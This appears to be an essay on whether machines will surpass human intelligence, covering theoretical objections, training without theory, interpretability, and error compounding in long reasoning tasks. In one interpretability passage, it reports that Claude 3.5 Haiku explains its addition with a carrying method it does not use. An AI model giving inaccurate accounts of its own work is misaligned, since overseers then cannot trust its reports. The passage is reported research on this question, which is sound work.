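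Turing had already pointed to another way out in a 1948 report, which Maguire and colleagues quote. He observed that a machine must sometimes fail to answer if its users won't tolerate an occasional wrong result. Gödel's theorem limits systems that never contradict themselves. A machine that guesses and is sometimes wrong, as people are, doesn't have to be such a system, and today's language models do contradict themselves.

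Maguire and colleagues add a short proof that nobody could detect a superhuman, or supermechanical, ability by asking questions. Suppose an examiner asks a sealed box a finite number of yes-or-no questions, gets the right answer every time, and concludes that the box will always be right. A second box could give all the same answers and still get a question wrong that the examiner never asked. So even if people could do something that no program can do, a program could imitate them through any test of finite length. They conclude that we should ask how useful machines are at particular tasks rather than whether they match human intelligence as a whole.

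Lucas and Penrose do make a claim about performance, since they identify statements that a given machine supposedly can't prove and a person can. But those statements interest almost no one except logicians. A machine could prove every theorem that mathematicians care about, faster than they could, and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore don't refute Lucas, and his argument gave no reason to expect that machines couldn't produce them.

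### Sonnets and strawberries

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected in 1949 that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that something thinks is to be that thing. We can't be sure that other people think either, so we politely assume that they do. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day. The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing thought that if a machine could keep giving answers like these, few people would insist that it was only pretending.

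Some people would say that a machine without feeling or understanding doesn't really think, and they might be right. Turing admitted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it to answer his question. The extrapolation from pi to general intelligence doesn't depend on solving it either, because it concerns whether machines will do intellectual tasks better than people. A machine could write a better sonnet than a person without feeling anything, just as y-cruncher calculates pi without any concept of a circle. Searle's Chinese room doesn't count against the extrapolation, because Searle allows that the room might give perfect answers. These objections matter a great deal to how people ought to treat machines, but they would bear on performance only if some task required feeling or understanding, and then we would see machines fail at it.

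Turing also listed things people said a machine would never do, such as have a sense of humour, learn from experience and enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, had a single purpose and could store very little.

### A proof that learning is infeasible

Van Rooij and colleagues, by contrast, accept that human thought is a form of computation. They deny only that anyone could feasibly obtain the program by training a machine on human behaviour. They therefore object to the discovery premise as much as to the process premise.

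They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and every learning method that anyone will ever invent. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. From these she must find a program, within some limit on its length, that behaves even slightly like a person. If A(s) is the program's behaviour in situation s, B the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ the set of those that a person might show in s, she succeeds if

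Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, it is 1%, and the program has to do only a little better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as the description of a situation gets longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, where n is the length of the description. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

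The proof compares this task with an artificial puzzle. The solver receives examples labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must determine which is true. Computer scientists have shown that, if a widely believed conjecture holds, this is intractable because the time required by any method grows so fast that the puzzle is impractical to solve for long examples.

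Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast way of learning human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine giving this method the examples from the puzzle instead, and testing the resulting program on new ones. Whether the program beats chance would show whether the labels follow a pattern. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so the fast learning method can't exist. They conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", and that careful tests will always expose them.

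Guerzhoy (2024) published a rebuttal within two months, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Guerzhoy accepts that no method can learn every possible pattern quickly, which computer scientists have known for decades, but argues that Ingenia needs to learn only human behaviour. A method that can do this might still fail completely on the puzzle. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol for the distribution of human behaviour and for an arbitrary distribution, but their proof works only for the arbitrary one.

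Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the right labels for photographs". The proof would then imply that no machine could learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, even though neural networks had learned to do this by 2012. It would even imply that no machine could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

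Human behaviour is full of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method can exploit this structure through its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern it tends to find. Children, for example, learn much of their behaviour by watching and listening to other people, which they can do because evolution has given them a suitable brain. The proof doesn't rule out engineers finding a suitable design as well.

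Repairing the proof would require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, and then a demonstration that it is among the patterns that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers one possible way to do this. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms, such as those used in cryptography, produce outputs that no one can learn to predict from examples. But people need pencil and paper to run them, and if the data includes their written working, the learning problem may become easy. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn to think like people.

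The evidence since then favours Guerzhoy. Guessing the next word in a document is the kind of task that Ingenia faces, and language models do far better than chance at it, even with very long documents. Van Rooij and colleagues could point out that the models still behave differently from people under close examination, but surpassing people doesn't require behaving like them. A program that copied Shanks faithfully would repeat his error of leaving out a zero in the 248th term. The version of AlphaGo that taught itself go surpassed people without learning from human games.

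### Complex systems

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that intelligence is an ability of the brain, a complex system that constantly interacts with its surroundings and changes how it works. They say that no equations describe such a system well enough to predict it, and that data about its past are a poor guide to its future. Since computers can run only mathematical models, they conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence.

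Deutsch would reply that universality guarantees a program that can imitate a brain. That makes such a program possible in principle, but Landgrebe and Smith can answer that nobody will ever have the measurements or equations needed to write it. Their argument is therefore strongest against plans to copy a particular brain.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is much weaker against machines that think differently from people. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, yet its simulated storms behave much like real ones. Similarly, a machine could reason as well as a mathematician without predicting any actual mathematician's next thought. Traffic is also a complex system, and self-driving cars navigate it using rough predictions of what other drivers will do. To rule out such machines, Landgrebe and Smith would have to name a task that people can do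 and that requires an exact model of a complex system, but people have no such model of each other or of themselves.

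## Whether intelligence must be understood before machines surpass it

Building a machine with general intelligence may not require the equations for a brain, even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will ever have them. The discovery premise is that people can either work out the process of general intelligence or train a system that carries it out. Training might require much less understanding than working out the process.

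"Understanding" intelligence can mean being able to define the goal, having a method that reaches it, or knowing how a working system works. By the time ENIAC calculated pi, people had all three kinds of understanding. They could define pi as a ratio, they had Machin's formula, and they could explain every step of the program.

### A definition that yields no machine

The best-known exact definition of the goal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from the idea that an agent is intelligent if it can achieve goals in many different environments, and turn this into a score, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

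Υ(a) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(a, μ), summing over every environment μ in E

- a is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person at a keyboard.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
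- V(a, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment. Every extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

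Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligence includes Occam's razor, the habit of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which would count as wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

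The measure gives higher scores to programs that do well in many environments. Deep Blue plays chess very well but can do nothing else, and chess has a tiny weight because it is a complex environment. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score lower than a very simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because the simple program learns a little in almost every environment. By the same reasoning, y-cruncher would score close to zero.

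Legg and Hutter also describe the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, one has to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. The definition of pi didn't produce any digits either until Archimedes thought of using polygons, but there is provably no exact method to find for AIXI.

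One can still approximate the score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs in a very simple programming language, treated each as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned in them. They didn't need to calculate weights, because each extra bit makes a program half as likely to come up. They also threw out any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. Researchers can use a test like this to rank agents, but not to work out how to build a better one.

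Programs that approximate AIXI itself also exist, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says they remain impractical. This Google DeepMind report, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, concedes that their theory is not the main driver of modern AI. It adds that engineers may build superintelligence before anyone has a unified theory of it, and compares such a theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell engineers how to build an engine. The history of steam engines strengthens the comparison, since they had been in use for more than a century when Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824.

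### Chess, Go and language

Machines surpassed people at chess with a method that people had written out in full. A traditional chess program lists its legal moves, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions with a formula and works backwards, assuming that each side chooses its best move. Deep Blue's programmers wrote both the search and the scoring formula, so of all the famous successes of AI, this one is the most like the calculation of pi. *The Curve of Capability*, a forum post, reports that each doubling of computing power added roughly the same number of points to a chess program's rating.

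The same approach failed in Go. A typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and about 250 in Go, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million positions (35⁴) in chess and 3.9 billion (250⁴) in Go. Nobody could write a good formula for scoring Go positions either. Programmers tried to make up for this by coding what human players knew, but according to *The Curve of Capability*, some of the resulting programs didn't improve on faster processors.

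Progress came first from Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing many games to the end, largely at random, and counting the wins. Later programs learned by playing against themselves. In these programs, a neural network estimates who is winning and which moves are worth considering, and a search uses these estimates to choose moves for both sides. Training then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual results and to the moves the search rated highest. A better network improves the next search, and the cycle repeats for millions of games.

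People supplied the rules of Go, the search and the training procedure, but nobody wrote down what a strong position looks like. Aaronson wrote in *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, that this had changed his mind about AI. Ten years earlier, it had been far from obvious that known methods would work so well with just faster computers and more data.

Developers specify even less for language models, because most uses of language have no rules of play or final score. They train the model to predict text and then reward good answers, without writing down how to translate a poem or find a bug in a program.

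Genewein and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why this works. Predicting very varied text well amounts to compressing it, which requires finding the patterns behind it. An ideal predictor of this sort is a component of AIXI. They describe the argument as neither complete nor conclusive, and they made it after the models had succeeded.

People therefore needed a method in all three cases, but not the same kind. Machin's formula is a way to calculate pi, while self-play is a way to become good at Go that someone can invent without being good at Go. The discovery premise is much easier to satisfy if a method for acquiring general intelligence is enough.

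### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), thinks that trying to write down a skill is usually a mistake. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. In several fields, he says, researchers built in what they knew, which was satisfying and helped at first. Progress then leveled off, and eventually someone overtook them with a more general method and far more computation.

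Most computer chess researchers had been working on programs that used human understanding of the game, and Deep Blue's massive search dismayed them. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs that did much more calculation beat programs full of knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to program machines to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks now learn what to look for.

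Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers who assume that computers will stay as they are can do little except add human knowledge, but computers become much more powerful within a few years. He says two methods, search and learning, seem to keep improving however much computing they get. He also thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build into AI systems only the means of discovering things.

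The history of pi supports only part of this, because the records also depended on people discovering fast multiplication. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AI. Giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and the breakthroughs came from ways of searching less, such as good estimates of which positions are promising. The vision networks that Sutton praises as an example also use a human insight, convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image. People still have to make discoveries, but increasingly about how machines can learn rather than about the skill itself.

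### The Library of Turing

Sutton's examples are all successes. A sceptic can reply that general intelligence might be too hard to find even with vast computing power. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt (2015) makes this argument in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He imagines a library that contains every possible computer program. He accepts that one of these programs must describe a mind far better than any human one, but he doubts that anyone will ever find that program.

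Trying every program in turn would take far too long, even to find a short one. Husfeldt considers a program of 23 characters that prints "Hello, world!", in an alphabet of up to 128 characters. A computer that had checked a billion programs a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10²⁶. There are 128¹³, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷, programs of only 13 characters, so it wouldn't have finished even those. Using a million such computers would add fewer than three characters to the length they could cover.

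Husfeldt accepted that there are better ways to search, since evolution produced the human brain through a series of small improvements. But he thought people did not know how to recognise such a path or follow it efficiently, and he considered machine learning an unlikely route. He added that for many problems that look easy, a generation of researchers had found nothing better than exhaustive search.

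The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (Häggström, 2015). He agrees that blind search would fail, but points out that search has to be blind only when a library has no structure. If similar programs had nothing in common, programmers couldn't write useful software. Evolution found the brain without understanding anything, and people can imitate evolution while using their intelligence to take much larger steps. Häggström thought there was a good chance of superintelligence before 2100. Aaronson made a related criticism in *Quickies* when the AI researcher François Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem against an intelligence explosion. According to the theorem, no method beats brute-force search on random problems, but Aaronson objected that the problems people care about aren't random.

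Training shows how much structure can help. If a network had a billion internal numbers and each could take only two values, there would be 2^1,000,000,000 possible networks, far too many to try. Training instead calculates, for each number, whether a slight increase would make the errors larger or smaller, and then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that reduces the errors. A commenter on Häggström's post noted that choosing a network's numbers is a hard problem in the technical sense. That is true of finding the best possible network in the worst case, but developers only need a good one.

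Events have also complicated Husfeldt's appeal to hard problems. In a footnote, he cited two conjectures as exact versions of his claim, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each of n variables makes a logical formula true. There are 2ⁿ choices, and under the hypothesis, the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with n (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). In October 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI both proved the hypothesis false. A simpler refutation followed within about a month (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

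The result makes no difference to practical searches. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm starts to do better than trying every possibility at 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any problem that fits into a computer's memory, the algorithm is still an exhaustive search. The refutation also does not affect Husfeldt's other example, the conjecture that P is not equal to NP.

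Husfeldt was therefore right about exhaustive search, but he underestimated machine learning, which produced the systems that disproved the hypothesis he had cited. He did say that he might be wrong, and that he was betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he couldn't define.

### How a language model adds two numbers

Training can thus produce a skill that nobody wrote down. Researchers can then try to find out how the trained system works, much as biologists study an animal they didn't design. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from parts easier to interpret, traced which parts influenced which as it produced an answer, and checked their conclusions by changing the activity of the corresponding parts in the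 original.

One of their examples was the sum 36 + 59. The model didn't use the method that children learn at school. It worked along two paths at the same time:

- One path estimated the rough size of the answer, at somewhere near 92.
- The other worked out only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Together these give 95. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within five of the right answer. Here the estimate is 92, which is closer to 95 than to 85. The last-digit path works like a small table of memorised sums. Parts of it also became active when there was no written sum, for instance when the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number.

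When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is how people explain addition in its training texts. The model had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and nothing in its training had made the explanation match the calculation. People often can't explain how they do something either, as Polanyi's cyclists show, but the result means that developers can't find out how a model works just by asking it.

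Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured only part of what the model was doing. Addition is also an unusually easy case, because people already understand it. In research on a new theorem or a medical diagnosis, nobody knows in advance what the paths should look like.

### Two predictions about understanding

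Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* ridiculed people for hoping to build a program like Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its developers trained it, and it could add before anyone looked inside to see how. The commentator in the parable who blamed a lack of computing power came close to the lesson Sutton drew twelve years later.

Yudkowsky compared working without the key insight to shooting blindfolded at a distant target, and wrote, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." This has turned out to be false as a general rule. Training differs from shooting blindfolded because each attempt shows roughly how to adjust the next, and there can be billions of attempts. But developers can train only for what they can measure. Predicting text and winning at Go are easy to score, while wisdom and good research are much harder, so insight into the goal may still matter there.

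Deutsch's claim that an advance in philosophy must come first is harder to judge, because no machine can yet do everything that people can. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, with weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and reliable planning. Deutsch can therefore argue that these weaknesses exist because the advance is still missing.

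But Deutsch's claim that building a machine that creates new explanations takes a philosophical theory of creativity has become less plausible. Systems built without one have disproved a conjecture that experts had relied on for decades, which is surprising if he is right. Deutsch might answer that finding a proof is not the same as explaining something. But evolution produced people without any theory of creativity, so the theory can't be necessary in principle. It might still be necessary in practice if the only other route took hundreds of millions of years, but the progress of learned systems since 2012 suggests there are faster ones.

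The discovery premise therefore doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence as fully as people understood pi. Training may still fall short of general intelligence, but the lack of a theory is no longer a strong reason to think it will.

### What is lost without understanding

A commenter on *Artificial Addition* compared artificial general intelligence to the apple that William Tell shot off his son's head, because a near miss could be worse than not shooting at all. If people don't understand why a system works, it may stop working without their knowing why.

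A developer could test a language model on every sum of two numbers below 100, but there are 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. Adding by carrying doesn't need such testing, because a short proof shows that it gives the right answer for numbers of any length. Mathematicians can also prove that the Chudnovsky formula for pi is correct, so its trillionth digit is as certain as its tenth, apart from faults in the program or the hardware. Nobody has a comparable proof that a language model's answers are correct.

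Tests do provide some evidence. If a system passes n randomly chosen tests without a mistake, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, or about one in 1,000 after 3,000 passes. But this holds only if later cases come from the same source as the tests. If users start asking different kinds of questions, the figure no longer applies, and nobody can say which differences matter without knowing how the system works.

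The sealed boxes that Maguire and colleagues imagined have the same problem. Legg and Hutter point out that tests of randomness have it too. Someone who knew the tests could design a sequence that passed them all and still followed a hidden rule.

Sometimes people can check the answer instead of the system. OpenAI formalised its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Szeider confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. People can rely on the proof without knowing how the model found it. But the check covers only that proof and doesn't show whether the model's next answer will be right.

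## Whether AI systems can reason at length without error

Long reasoning takes many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones, so a system that is nearly always right at each step can still go wrong somewhere in most long tasks. Programs that calculate pi hardly ever make such errors. The transfer premise is that machines' advantages in arithmetic carry over to general intelligence, and exactness looks like the advantage least likely to do so.

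A language model runs on the same chips as a pi program, but it learns its steps in training. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats. Its training doesn't guarantee that the most likely token is the right one. Developers can make the model always pick the most likely token, but then it tends to repeat the same mistakes.

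### How errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step therefore has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). For a 99% chance of getting through a million steps, it needs an error rate of about one in a hundred million per step, because the 1% risk is spread over a million steps.

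| Accuracy per step | Chance of no mistake in 1,000 steps | Steps before the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | about 690 |
| 99.99% | 90% | about 6,900 |
| 99.999% | 99% | about 69,000 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. The longest task that a model can finish with success rate s is

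H = ln s / ln p

Going from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one point on a test of single questions, but it makes H ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore give the impression that progress is slowing when it isn't. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions to reach a gloomier conclusion, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means producing text one token at a time.)

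The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that a single mistake ruins the task, but often neither is true. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right and corrects 99% of its mistakes. Its effective error rate falls to one in 100,000, and its chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. But if one mistake makes the next more likely, the formula overestimates the chance of success.

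### Long multiplication

In 2023 the leading language models couldn't reliably do multiplication that children do on paper. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and it got 59% right. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers got longer.

They then tried to fix this with training. They gave GPT-3, an older model, about 1.8 million multiplication problems with answers, in sizes up to three digits by three or four digits by two. It became almost perfect on new problems of those sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it on the step-by-step working, and when they spent $90,000 to keep training it long after it had stopped improving on the sizes it knew.

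A child who has learned the method can multiply numbers of any length, given enough patience. GPT-3 seems to have learned patterns that determine only part of the answer. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, but that isn't enough to multiply two three-digit numbers, because the product has three or four digits between the first and the last.

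Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, might be inherently limited at tasks that require many steps of reasoning. But they tested models that had little or no training in working through a problem before answering.

### Four puzzles

Developers later trained reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested several of them on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to help and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is seven for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

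Each model tried each size of puzzle 25 times. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, every model failed every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write out less of their reasoning, although they were well under their output limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help.

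*The Illusion of Thinking* drew a reply the same month, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It objects that some of the failures come from limits on the length of the answer. This must be true of the largest puzzles, because 15 disks take 32,767 moves and the models had at most 64,000 tokens, less than two per move. But *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' success rate plummeted after five or six disks. Seven disks take 127 moves, which leaves about 500 tokens per move, so the limit is a poor explanation for failures at that size.

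The *Comment* also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. A boat that holds three can't take six or more pairs across under these rules, so a model that failed to get them across had not made a mistake.

Its broader objection is that the tests can't distinguish reasoning from "typing". Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that the models had worked out what to do but failed to carry it out, since they followed a correct plan for many steps before going wrong. That is a fair defence of the models' reasoning, but it doesn't support the transfer premise. Machines beat people at calculating pi because they could carry out a known plan for as long as anyone liked.

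### Adding up words

Sinha and colleagues designed a test that measures only how well a model carries out a plan. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, answered without writing out any working, it had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

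The models also became less accurate as they went along. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the conversation. When they corrected all the earlier answers, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. When they put in wrong answers, the models made more mistakes of their own, and larger models were as susceptible as small ones. A likely reason is that a model trained to continue text will continue a text full of mistakes by making more. But the accuracy of reasoning models held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

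The last test measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time:

- GPT-5: 2,176
- Claude Sonnet 4: 432
- Grok 4: 384
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 120

Even very large models couldn't get past six steps without writing out their working. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Few people would do as well, but at that rate GPT-5 would make about a hundred mistakes in a million steps, while a short program would make none.

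### A million moves without a mistake

Two months later, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap, non-reasoning model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They did this by changing how they organised the work, not by using a more accurate model.

First, they split the task as finely as possible, so that each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The model never saw the rest of the history, so the history couldn't confuse it.

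Then the calls voted. For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose a model call is wrong one time in 1,000. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

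Voting works only if the calls don't all make the same mistake. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong in both. In the full run, though, shared mistakes were more common than chance would predict. Very long or badly formatted answers often meant that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, so the system discarded them and called the model again. One move still took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

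Ordinary computers also owe some of their exactness to error correction. Meyerson and colleagues note that single bits get lost or flipped all the time, but error correction lets programmers ignore this. Their experiment shows that the same approach can make a learned system extremely reliable if someone can divide the task into small steps and the model usually gets each one right.

Both conditions were easy to meet for the Tower of Hanoi because the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. They admit that anyone could solve the puzzle with a short program, which would do almost instantly what took the system more than three million calls. Splitting the task up also means that a model sees only the current position, so it can't tell that an earlier move was a mistake or go back and fix it. *LEAD* (2026), a later study that uses the same puzzle, treats this inability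 to recover as the bottleneck in long reasoning.

### How long a task AI agents can finish

Most work isn't a million small steps of the same kind. An engineer debugging a complicated program has to remember what they have already tried, because each fix reveals new problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives this as a typical long task, and measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

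GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, which was too low. METR's latest results were published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

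If the compounding formula applied, an increase from GPT-5's horizon to a 40-hour week would mean agents had become about 17 times less likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work.

The exact horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon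 from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

When agents fail at long tasks, they may have slipped along the way, or they may be unable to do some part of the task at all. METR helps to distinguish these explanations by running each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task near its horizon, only about 3% of those tasks would end in six successes or six failures. In fact, it succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third, where voting can't help. Most of the variation therefore comes from what the task requires, and much less from random slips.

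Success half the time is also a far lower standard than anyone would accept from a pi program. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's horizon for 80% success was only 25 minutes, whereas the compounding formula predicts 44. By the same formula, its horizon for 99% success would be about two minutes. METR doesn't report that figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

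Agents do much worse outside METR's tidy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates METR's results to September 2026 and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from real work inside the company, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, since the 26.7 hours is a projection from other benchmarks and some of the tasks OpenAI's staff set may have been impossible. But METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

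### Catching mistakes

The simplest way to make a model's arithmetic exact is to let it use a calculator or write a program. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 small multiplications. A model that got each one right 99.9% of the time would have a 67% chance of avoiding a mistake in those alone. With a calculator, it only has to copy 40 digits, which it would do correctly 96% of the time at the same accuracy. Sinha and colleagues point out that this works only for steps that someone can turn into a program, and that the model still has to call the right tool correctly.

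Another remedy is to get the answer twice, as people do for pi records. This helps only if the two methods don't share a weakness, and Numberworld has strict rules about such overlap. For example, someone might calculate the square root of pi twice, using different formulas for pi but the same square-root routine. A bug in that routine would make both results wrong in the same way, so they would still match. Asking one model the same question twice has a similar flaw, because both answers come from the same training.

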